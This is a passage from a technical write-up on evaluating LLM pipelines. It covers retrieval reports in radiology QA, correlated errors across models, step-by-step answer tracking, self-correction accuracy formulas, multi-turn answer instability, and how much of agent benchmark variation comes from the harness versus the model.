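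The results support a weaker conclusion, that the whole report-writing system improves on a single retrieval pass. The two gains are nearly the same size, and the fact that only one is significant doesn't show that they differ. Besides the write-up, the middle condition also lacked separate searches for each option and repeated attempts, so the report may have helped because it contained better evidence. Giving the models the raw passages that GPT-4o-mini used to write each report would separate the effect of the write-up from that of the evidence.

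### Which models gained

With the reports, 30 of the 34 models answered more questions correctly, one stayed level and three did worse. After correction for the number of tests, 11 gains were statistically significant and none of the losses was. This selection shows the range:

| Model | Correct zero-shot (of 169) | Correct with reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 91 | 128 | +37 |
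| Gemma-3-4B | 86 | 121 | +35 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 94 | 129 | +35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 107 | 132 | +25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 138 | 154 | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 134 | 147 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 148 | +4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 146 | 144 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 148 | 142 | −6 |

The ten models that scored below 70% zero-shot produced 235 of the 395 additional correct answers. They gained 14 points on average, while the 13 models that scored above 80% gained only 2. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model gains, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 both made significant gains. The next section covers why an added step tends to help weak models more than strong ones.

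The ranking also changed. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest zero-shot score but tied for 15th place when the models had the reports, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rose to first. Each pipeline was run only once, so a difference of six questions can easily be chance, but the example shows the risk of using zero-shot scores to choose a model for another pipeline.

### Reruns, related models and the panel

Each model answered once per pipeline, at the least random settings available. Without reruns, it is impossible to tell how many of the 57 class moves would have happened by chance, as some did in the invented transition table. R varies less than a single model's result because it averages over 34 models. If ten models each had an even chance of getting a question right and the other 24 always gave the same result, R would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs. Chance can therefore move a question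 across a class boundary, but it can't produce a loss of 25 models.

R also depends on which models are in the panel. With only the 13 models that scored above 80% zero-shot, mean R would have risen from 0.84 to 0.86, instead of from 0.74 to 0.81. Because these models were selected for their high zero-shot scores, regression to the mean makes their gain look slightly too small. An organisation that only switches between strong models should expect the smaller effect. The study's class shares are also specific to its panel, as Farajiamiri and colleagues acknowledge.

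Also, 24 of the 34 models come from just five families (Qwen, Llama, OpenAI, Gemma and DeepSeek), and models in the same family may share training data and methods. If seven Qwen models make the same mistake, R falls by 0.21, even though they may provide much less evidence than seven unrelated models would. The study does not correct for this. The panel also includes Mistral Large, which extracted the keywords for the reports.

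Some of the published numbers contain slips:

- The mean entropy with reports is given as 0.40 for all questions, but the means for the two datasets are 0.20 and 0.38. Weighted by the number of questions, these average 0.31, which also matches the reported mean change of −0.19 from 0.50.
- The median gain in R is given as 0.07, "approximately one additional model". One model is 0.03. With 169 questions, the median has to be a whole number of models, and the preprint's supplement gives it as 0.06, which is two. The mean gain is 0.07.
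- The changes in H and R have the same p-value, 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, although their reported effect sizes are −0.93 and 0.45. One of the p-values may be a copying error.

None of these reverses the main finding. The total number of correct answers matches the sum of the 34 models' scores in both pipelines, so the rise in mean R is sound. Mean R also rises in both datasets, by 0.06 on Benchmark-RadQA and 0.08 on Board-RadQA.

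### The earlier study with 25 models

The same retrieval system appeared earlier, in December 2025, in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*. On the 104 benchmark questions, the average accuracy of 25 models was 67% zero-shot, 69% with conventional retrieval and 75% with the evidence reports. On the 65 board questions, the reports raised average accuracy from 81% to 88%.

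The conventional retrieval condition was at a small disadvantage. Its prompt let models say they didn't know the answer, which counted as wrong, while the zero-shot prompt told them to pick an option. Some of the gap between conventional retrieval and the reports may come from letting models say they didn't know.

For the six largest models combined, the gain from the reports was not significant (p = 0.147). The net changes were small, but answers again changed in both directions. On average, 14.3% of answers to the benchmark questions changed from wrong to right, but accuracy rose by only 7.5 points, so about 7% must have changed from right to wrong. DeepSeek-R1 corrected six answers but changed eight from right to wrong, while GPT-5 corrected seven without changing any right answers to wrong.

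The earlier study also checked the quality of the evidence, which the 34-model study did not. A radiologist judged the retrieved material relevant for only 48 of the 104 benchmark questions, under a standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48, the reports raised average accuracy from 68% to 81%. Judging from the overall averages, accuracy on the other 56 rose only from about 66% to 69%. The material was relevant for a larger share of the board questions (48 of 65), perhaps because exam questions use more standard terms.

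The same radiologist scored 68% on the benchmark questions with the retrieved evidence and 51% without it, so the evidence helped a human reader too. Models took an average of 54 seconds per question zero-shot and 324 seconds with the reports, including the time to write them.

The two studies overlap too much to confirm each other independently. They use the same 169 questions and the same retrieval system, and all 25 of the earlier models are in the later panel. Both give July 1 to August 22, 2025 as the dates for running the locally hosted models, so the later study probably reuses many of the earlier answers. An independent replication would need new questions and a different source of evidence.

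### How often different models make the same mistake

A second model is a good safeguard only if it fails on different questions from the first. In radiology, the reports gave all the models a common source of error, but models share many errors even without such a source. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

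Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that switching to another company's leading model protects less against shared errors than one might expect. However, random choice is a low baseline for agreement. Even unrelated models could agree because some wrong options are more plausible than others, or because errors in the answer key mark the same correct answers as wrong.

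A better baseline for a pair of models is how often the other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates this from five runs of each model on every question, and counts a pair as unusually similar only if it agrees more often than the baseline. The study also separately measures how often both models are wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The first measure matters more to someone planning to switch models, because a different wrong answer is still wrong. The second also matters to someone using another model as a check, because two different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement.

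Different models can also make very similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 without the questions whose outcomes the models might have seen in training. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong in the same direction, but this also applies to humans.

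Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation without necessarily reducing shared errors by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the rate of shared errors is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

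Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With an error correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%, and with 0.26 it rises to 8.2%. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but the second model accepted only 10% of false claims, the joint rate would be 6.3%, so in this example a more accurate second model helps more than a less similar one.

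Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of this size in 15 open-weight models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, error correlations averaged 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs and 8.9% in cross-family pairs. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher for cross-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so testing the two models in question is better than relying on their coming from different companies. These figures describe probes, and the size of the family effect may differ for written answers.

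Correlated errors also limit how much a large panel can show. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that nine leading models used as judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. If every pair of n votes has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 34 models is equivalent to about three independent votes. The correlation in the radiology panel is unknown, but the shared reports probably raised it on questions like number 5, where many models moved to the same wrong answer.

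## Finding which step of a pipeline changes the answers

On some radiology questions, the shared reports caused many models to switch from the right answer to the same wrong one. Comparing only the zero-shot and final answers can't show whether the keyword extraction, the search or the write-up caused these errors. An evaluator has to track the answers through each step of the pipeline to find out.

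### Logging an answer after every step

The method that uses the least compute is to record a provisional answer after each step. The software copies the model's context, prompts the model for a final answer using the copy, and then deletes the copy. Asking in the main run would leave the early answer in the context, where it could influence later steps.

Suppose a pipeline adds retrieval and then a revision step, in which the model reviews its answer. A log for 100 questions might look like this (invented figures):

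| Step | Right before | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 70 | 8 | 12 | 74 |
| Revision | 74 | 5 | 3 | 72 |

The whole pipeline gains 2 points, but the log shows that retrieval gained more than that and revision lost some of it. Comparing only the first and last answers would find 18 flips, while the log contains 28, because five questions changed twice. Revision fixed two answers that retrieval had made wrong and undid three of retrieval's corrections.

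A log shows when an answer changed, but an earlier step may have caused the change. For example, a badly written search query may not affect the answer until the passages arrive. To test a suspected step, the evaluator can go back to the state saved just before it and run the rest of the pipeline several times with the step and several times without it. Everything earlier stays fixed, and the differences between runs of the same version show how many flips to expect by chance. The radiology researchers made a similar comparison when they replaced the written report with raw passages, though their test changed more than one thing.

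The effect of a step can also depend on which other steps are in the pipeline. Suppose revision alone raises the model's score from 70% to 73%, but lowers it from 74% to 72% after retrieval. An evaluator would then estimate revision's effect as +3 points by adding it to the bare model, but −2 points by removing it from the full pipeline. With two optional steps, it is practical to run all four combinations, but ten steps have 1,024, so it makes more sense to remove each step from the full pipeline in turn and then test combinations of the few that matter.

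### A model of one step

Let A be the accuracy before a step. If a right answer stays right with probability a, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability b, the accuracy afterwards is

A′ = aA + b(1 − A)

If a step keeps 95% of right answers right (a = 0.95) and corrects 20% of wrong ones (b = 0.20), a model at 90% accuracy falls to 0.95 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 87.5%. A model at 60% rises to 0.95 × 60 + 0.20 × 40 = 65%. The same step lowers the stronger model's accuracy because that model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix.

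If the step repeats with the same a and b, accuracy approaches the value at which gains and losses balance:

A* = b / (1 − a + b)

The limit here is 0.20/0.25, or 80% accuracy, for both models. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by a − b, which is 0.75, so after three rounds the models are at about 84% and 72%. Answers keep changing even at the limit, where each round turns 4% of all answers from right to wrong and corrects another 4%.

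A step helps only if the model starts below A*. With b = 0.20, a model at 90% gains accuracy only if a is above 0.978. The formula also helps explain why the radiology reports helped weaker models more. In the 25-model study, the shares of benchmark answers that the reports corrected or made wrong imply an a of about 0.90, a b of about 0.43 and an A* of about 81%. A model with these average values would lose accuracy if it started above 81%, though individual models differ.

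*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives these formulas for a model that repeatedly revises its own answers. It calls *a* the confidence level and *b* the critique score, two measures from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024).

Rerun variation alone can produce an a below 1 and a b above 0. In the earlier example of 500 tasks, 300 always passed and 100 passed half the time. If a step only reruns the pipeline, a is 325/350 = 0.93 and b is 25/150 = 0.17. These figures resemble those of a real revision step, yet the average accuracy stays at 70%. Estimates of a and b therefore need a rerun control too.

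The long-run limit also assumes that a and b stay constant, which is often false because questions differ. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. It never changes 80 of those correct answers, but each of the other ten correct answers has an even chance of switching permanently to a wrong one in each round. The model never corrects the ten questions it got wrong. On average, the first round makes five correct answers wrong, so a is 0.944 and b is 0. The formula predicts that accuracy will eventually fall to zero, but it will stop falling at 80%.

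Yang and colleagues also assume that only the latest answer affects the next one, and they enforced this by showing the model nothing else. In a conversation or an agent's loop, the context usually includes earlier answers and arguments too. An error the model has repeated four times may be harder to correct than a new one.

### Revision and repeated questioning

Yang and colleagues tested the formula by asking eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to answer the same questions from eight benchmarks again for five rounds. They estimated a and b from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy in all five. The predicted curves closely followed the observed ones. Accuracy approached the same limit even when they changed its starting value. When a perfect checker protected every right answer, making a equal to 1, accuracy approached 100%.

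An imperfect checker can still help. Suppose it flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and the model revises only the flagged answers. With the same revision step as before, a rises from 0.95 to 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995, while b falls from 0.20 to 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. The 90% model's accuracy then rises to 91% instead of falling to 87.5%. This assumes that revision affects flagged answers the same way as the rest.

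Pressure from a user can make a model abandon correct answers, even without new evidence. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tests this by asking a question and then sending the same short follow-up nine times, at temperature 0. The table shows accuracy on the first turn and on the worst later turn for MathQA, a set of math word problems.

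| Follow-up | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Choosing the worst turn exaggerates the loss a little, because accuracy also varies by chance. But in a control with 500 questions, repeating the question to Gemini without a follow-up changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.8 points. The follow-ups therefore caused most of the larger drops.

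He and colleagues estimated a and b from 80% of the questions and predicted accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", their predictions for the tenth turn were off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. Their long-run forecasts are less reliable. For "Are you sure?", they predicted that Gemini's accuracy would approach 25.8%, but it never fell below 36.4% in the ten turns they observed.

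Repeated questioning can also raise a low score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained about 2 points. He and colleagues suggest that random switching may explain the gain. If a model guessed afresh among five options each time, a and b would both be 0.2, and its accuracy would move to 20% from any starting point. So a higher score after revision doesn't prove that the model found its mistakes.

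The same study also tested follow-ups that included a reworded version of the question. After "You are wrong", Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 80.4% to as low as 50.0% on MathQA, while GPT-4o's fell from 89.5% to 84.1% on MMLU. We can't tell from these results which model is steadier, because the benchmarks differ. The models are also old and the study gives no error bars, so its method is more useful than its exact figures. The "You are wrong" test is relevant to agents because an automatic checker that wrongly rejects an answer puts similar pressure on the model.

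### Information spread over several turns

An agent often receives the facts it needs a few at a time, which can cause errors even if every fact is correct. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving the model one of three versions of each task: the original instruction, the same information reworded as a list in one message, or the list items one message at a time. In one example, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

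The study tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, and ran each version of each instruction ten times. When models received all the items in one list, they kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so rewording did little harm. When the items arrived one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39% from the original. The true loss may be larger, because models could make several attempts in these conversations and only the best one counted.

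Most of the loss came from less reliable results. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of each instruction's ten scores. The 90th percentile fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the two more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the facts and then built on their wrong assumptions. Lowering the temperature to 0 made single-message answers much more repeatable but helped little in conversations.

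In a 2025 preprint by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 90.9% on four tasks when it received the full list of items at once and 59.1% when the items arrived one at a time. In an extra experiment, the user followed the last item by telling the model that its previous answers were wrong and repeating the full list, which raised the average to 76.6%. This recap fixed about 43% of the failures (17.5 of 40.9 points). In a fresh conversation, the same list would have fixed at least 78%, even if every task that failed with the list also failed in the conversation. The leftover conversation therefore accounts for much of the drop, and restarting with a clean summary is better than adding another correction.

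Newer models still show the loss. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. *TurnWise* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in a single turn.

Researchers disagree about why models do worse when they receive a task over several turns. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. Training can remove most of the loss in smaller models, which fits that view. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to match their own single-turn answers when the information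 arrived in pieces, and the models then reached 92 to 100% of their single-turn performance.

The version with the whole list in one message is important because rewording and splitting can have opposite effects. In *SCB* (2026), a similar test for systems that converse in speech, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the original question, 81.6% with the list and 76.6% when the items arrived separately. Rewording the question added 11.6 points, and splitting it took away 5.0. Comparing only the original question with the conversation would suggest that splitting the information helped by 6.6 points.

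### Missing and misleading evidence

When a pipeline includes retrieval, splitting a question also changes what the search finds. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) used the same three versions with 750 questions that each require several facts. They tested ten models with seven retrieval methods, running each question five times. In the conversations summarised below, each search used all the user's messages so far. The table gives average losses in F1, a score from 0 to 100 for word overlap with the reference answer, so a negative number is a gain.

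| Retrieval method | Loss from rewording | Further loss from splitting | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 11.7 | −5.2 | 6.5 |
| HippoRAG2 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| HippoRAG | 1.4 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No retrieval | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

BM25, which matches keywords, lost the most from rewording. The share of needed passages found in its top five results fell from 45.6% to 18.6%. Its repeated searches over a whole conversation found 35.3%, which explains why splitting the question recovered some of the loss. HippoRAG uses a language model to pick out names and other key terms before it searches, so rewording hardly affected it, but it lost more when the clues arrived separately. Improving the search query would therefore help BM25 most, while HippoRAG needs a better way to combine what it finds.

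Retrieving more of the needed passages doesn't always improve answers. Handa and Azad compared searching with only the latest message at each turn of a conversation to searching once with the original question. The searches across turns together found more of the needed passages (61.0% against 56.7%), but the answers were 7.1 points worse. They conclude that models fail to combine evidence from different turns. In their formal description, however, the model receives only the current turn's passages, along with the earlier messages and replies. If earlier passages drop out of the context, the software that builds the context causes part of the loss, and keeping those passages might fix it.

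Retrieval can also supply text that supports a wrong answer. *Context Rot*, a 2025 report by Chroma, which sells retrieval software, tested 18 models with long inputs. Adding one distractor, an incorrect statement similar to the needed fact, noticeably lowered success rates, and adding four lowered them further. According to The Decoder, Claude models often refused to answer in these tests, while GPT models tended to give plausible wrong answers. Both count as failures, but the rest of a pipeline can catch a refusal more easily than a plausible wrong answer. The distractors were planted, so these experiments don't show how often a real search returns misleading text.

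To measure the effect in a particular pipeline, an evaluator can add two runs to the earlier control with irrelevant text, one with passages known to contain the answer and one with passages that support a wrong option. If the model fails even with passages that contain the answer, better search won't help. The run with misleading passages gives an estimate of a for bad evidence, which is how often the model keeps a right answer after reading such passages.

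That probability can vary widely between models even when the added material is only a long conversation. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal agents that work with text and images, GPT-5 kept 94.0% of the answers it had got right at the start of a conversation, while the open models lost a far larger share.

### When direct and decomposed answers disagree

Some pipelines break a question into smaller ones. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step without retrieval, using nine models and 1,433 questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered each question directly, then with all the sub-questions in one prompt, then with each sub-question in a separate call. The researchers checked every set of sub-questions by hand, so badly chosen sub-questions can't explain the differences between the three methods.

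Decomposing questions into sub-questions mostly helped the smaller models. With the sub-questions in one prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 58.5% on Bamboogle, a set of two-step factual questions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little and sometimes lost accuracy, especially when the sub-questions were sent in separate calls.

The published figures allow estimates of a, the share of right answers a model keeps, and b, the share of wrong answers it corrects. On the MuSiQue benchmark with separate calls, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 24.5% to 31.2%, with an a of about 0.60 and a b of about 0.22. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 46.1%, with an a of about 0.76 and a b of about 0.11. GPT-5.1 kept a larger share of its right answers, but it had more of them to lose and corrected a smaller share of its errors. Many of those errors probably came from missing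 facts, which sub-questions can't supply.

Decomposition can still help a strong model by revealing doubtful answers. Madhwal and colleagues had the pipeline reply "I don't know" whenever the direct and decomposed answers disagreed. The next table shows the results for GPT-5.1 with all the sub-questions in one prompt. Coverage is the share of questions the pipeline still answered, precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that were withheld. The last column can be calculated from the others.

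| Benchmark | Direct accuracy | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 85% | 89% | 86% | 63% | 94% |
| Mintaka | 86% | 94% | 68% | 32% | 90% |
| FRAMES | 72% | 79% | 66% | 52% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 65% | 75% | 59% | 70% |

Precision depends on how often the model is wrong. Withholding answers at random would have a precision of 15% on Bamboogle and 46% on MuSiQue, so the check does much better than chance on both. However, about a third of the answers it withholds on Mintaka and FRAMES are right. The check reduces coverage more for weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B would answer only 48% of the Bamboogle questions.

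Asking the same question repeatedly catches far fewer errors than comparing direct answers with decomposed ones. Madhwal and colleagues also sampled seven direct answers per question and withheld the answer if none had a majority. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, this caught 5% of the errors, while the comparison with decomposed answers caught 59%. The model often gives the same wrong answer every time, so changing how it reaches the answer is more likely to reveal the error than sampling again.

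The check misses every error that the model repeats when the route changes. These made up 41% of GPT-5.1's wrong answers on MuSiQue and 68% on Mintaka. Asking the model whether it is sure can catch some of them. On CRAG, another factual benchmark, the F1 score for detecting errors, which combines precision and recall, was 0.53 for disagreement alone, 0.66 for asking the model, and 0.75 when an answer was withheld if either method flagged it.

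A working pipeline would also have to write its own sub-questions, and mistakes in those would make the answers differ more often. The check needs at least one more model call per question, and one for every sub-question if they run separately. When the answers differ, the check doesn't show which one is right, and sometimes both are wrong.

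## Separating the pipeline's effect from the model's

Tracing one model's answers step by step shows how a pipeline affects them. Comparing two agents is harder because they usually differ in both model and harness.

### A comparison that changes two things

Suppose two models take the same benchmark in two harnesses, with these invented scores:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
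| Model A | 60 | 72 | 66 |
| Model B | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| Mean | 63 | 67 | 65 |

If a company tests model A in harness 2 and takes model B's score from a leaderboard that uses harness 1, A will appear to lead by 6 points. But when both models run in harness 1, B leads by 6. The company's result combines A's 6-point deficit in harness 1 with the 12 points A gains by moving to harness 2. When both models run in harness 2, A leads by 10, so the difference between the models depends on the harness.

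A crossed design, which runs every model in every harness, lets an evaluator split each score into four parts:

score = grand mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The grand mean is 65. Model A averages 66, so its effect is +1, and B's is −1. The effects of harnesses 1 and 2 are −2 and +2. With these effects alone, A would score 65 + 1 + 2 = 68 in harness 2. It scores 72, so the interaction for that pairing is +4. The interaction is also +4 for B in harness 1, and −4 for the other two pairings.

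Squaring each effect and summing over the four scores gives 4 × 1² = 4 for the model, 4 × 2² = 16 for the harness and 4 × 4² = 64 for the interaction. These sums of squares total 84, the sum of the squared distances of the four scores from their mean of 65. The model accounts for 5% of the variation, the harness for 19% and the interaction for 76%. The model's share is small because the two models have similar average scores across these two harnesses, but their scores still differ by 6 or 10 points within a single harness.

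### Telling interaction from noise

With one run per model-harness pairing, the table has four scores, and the decomposition uses all four to estimate the grand mean, one model effect, one harness effect and one interaction. That leaves no data for estimating how much the scores would change on a rerun, so the estimated effects include any chance variation. Running each pairing several times provides that data.

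The interaction in the example comes from the 16-point difference between A's gain in harness 2 (+12) and B's (−4). That difference combines four scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single score. If a single score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, as was typical in the large SWE-bench experiment, the difference has a standard deviation of 3 points, and luck can't plausibly explain a difference of 16. The model's sum of squares is only 4, and noise alone would make it about 1.5² = 2.25 on average, so it is no evidence that the models differ on average.

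Chance affects scores much more on smaller benchmarks. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs unchanged as a control. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of results. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, while swapping the model flipped 26%. A rerun flip rate of 13% implies a standard deviation of about 3.8 points for a score on 45 tasks. The 16-point difference in the example would then be only about twice its standard deviation.

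One of their results shows how a single run can mislead. On the first run of 445 other tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, which was significant even after correction for the number of tests. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Liu and Han found some interactions too large to attribute to chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger task set. A likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue a reply that has hit the length limit. 34 of its attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. That lead is less certain, because it is the largest difference among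 21 comparisons and the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

### Five models in five medical harnesses

The medical study by Wang and colleagues tested every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses (OpenClaw, Hermes, ZeroClaw, Codex and Claude Code). Each combination ran on 107 tasks with three seeds, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks came from four environments, in which agents chose and ran clinical calculators, looked up facts in long patient histories, processed clinical data, or worked through hospital websites in a browser.

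The table gives each part's share of the variation in scores, in percent. The last column is calculated from the published shares.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Differences between runs | Interaction expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| Clinical data | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 | 12.7 |
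| Browser | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 | 5.8 |

Even with three runs per pairing, some noise remains in the averages and shows up as interaction. The expected amount depends on how many values can vary freely. Three runs of 25 pairings leave 25 × 2 = 50 free values for the differences between runs, and the interaction has 4 × 4 = 16. Noise alone should therefore produce an interaction share 16/50 as large as the run-to-run share. For the clinical data tasks, that is 12.7 of the 14.1 points observed for the interaction, so there is little sign of a real one.

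The same correction applies to the harness effect, which has four degrees of freedom. Wang and colleagues conclude that the harness and its interaction account for about a quarter of the variation. Subtracting the part expected from noise reduces this to about 17%.

No harness was best for every model and environment. The leading harness was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of the 20 combinations, both of which paired Claude Code with the model GPT-OSS-120B. On the browser tasks, that model scored 0.26 out of 1 with Claude Code and 0.00 with Codex. Qwen3.6-35B scored about the same with both, at 0.47 and 0.42.

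Many differences between harnesses came from runs that ended without an answer. In the two environments where the agent had to state an answer, Wang and colleagues compared how often each harness produced one and how the harnesses scored on the tasks they had all answered. In eight of ten combinations of model and environment, those scores differed by only 2 to 6 points, but the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 points. With Qwen3.6-35B, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs.

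The way the grader collects answers also affects the results. The agents had to write their answers to a file, but 14% of answers to calculation tasks and 17% of answers to patient-history tasks appeared only in the final reply. Wang and colleagues counted these answers. Grading only the files would have changed the ranking of the harnesses.

### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Wang and colleagues built a simple harness, MH-Lab, with three mechanisms they could switch off separately to find out which ones matter. Context management summarises older history when the context fills up. Planning keeps a written plan in view on every turn. Direct tool exposure lists all the tools; without it, the model has to search for a tool and then call it through a special command.

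The next table shows the results on the browser tasks, as scores out of 1.

| | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms on | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Change without context management | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Change without planning | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Change without direct tool exposure | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Both models needed context management, since without it the history outgrew the input limit in most runs. Planning and direct tool exposure seem to have helped only GPT-OSS-120B on these tasks. Without a plan, its median run fell from 176.5 turns to 63, apparently because it abandoned tasks sooner. The effect of an individual pipeline component therefore seems to depend on the model, although the smaller changes are uncertain with only three seeds. For example, the change from removing direct tool exposure varied by 0.14 between seeds.

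A mechanism can also have effects that the score doesn't show. On the calculation tasks, hiding the tools left Qwen3.6-35B's score unchanged but tripled its token use. In 95 of 96 runs, the model found a tool and then called it by name, and the harness rejected the call.

MH-Lab had a smaller input limit than the product harnesses so that it would often need to summarise. The product harnesses summarised in only 2 to 5% of runs, so context management can't explain most of the differences between them.

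### Large gaps in accuracy and cost

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps from a controlled comparison. Five models answered 139 questions from GAIA's two easier levels, with three attempts in each of three harnesses. ReAct, the simplest, alternates between reasoning and actions. The second harness divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that can ask for revisions. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out.

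On the level 2 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points. The harness effects differed between models (interaction test, p < 0.0001). Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models on level 2, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness.

The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. Counting them as wrong, as the main analysis does, halves the gap to 14 points. ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The other two harnesses shared one set of tools, and their estimated advantages over ReAct were nearly the same for Opus, so the tools may explain much of the gap.

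The Claude Haiku 4.5 results are cleaner evidence that the loop itself affects scores. With the same tools, the model scored clearly lower on level 1 when it had to plan everything first than when it used the planner, actor and rater.

In other comparisons, the harness mainly changed the cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 Terminal-Bench Pro tasks, once in each of three harnesses.

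| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000–37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000–843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1.1–1.5 million |

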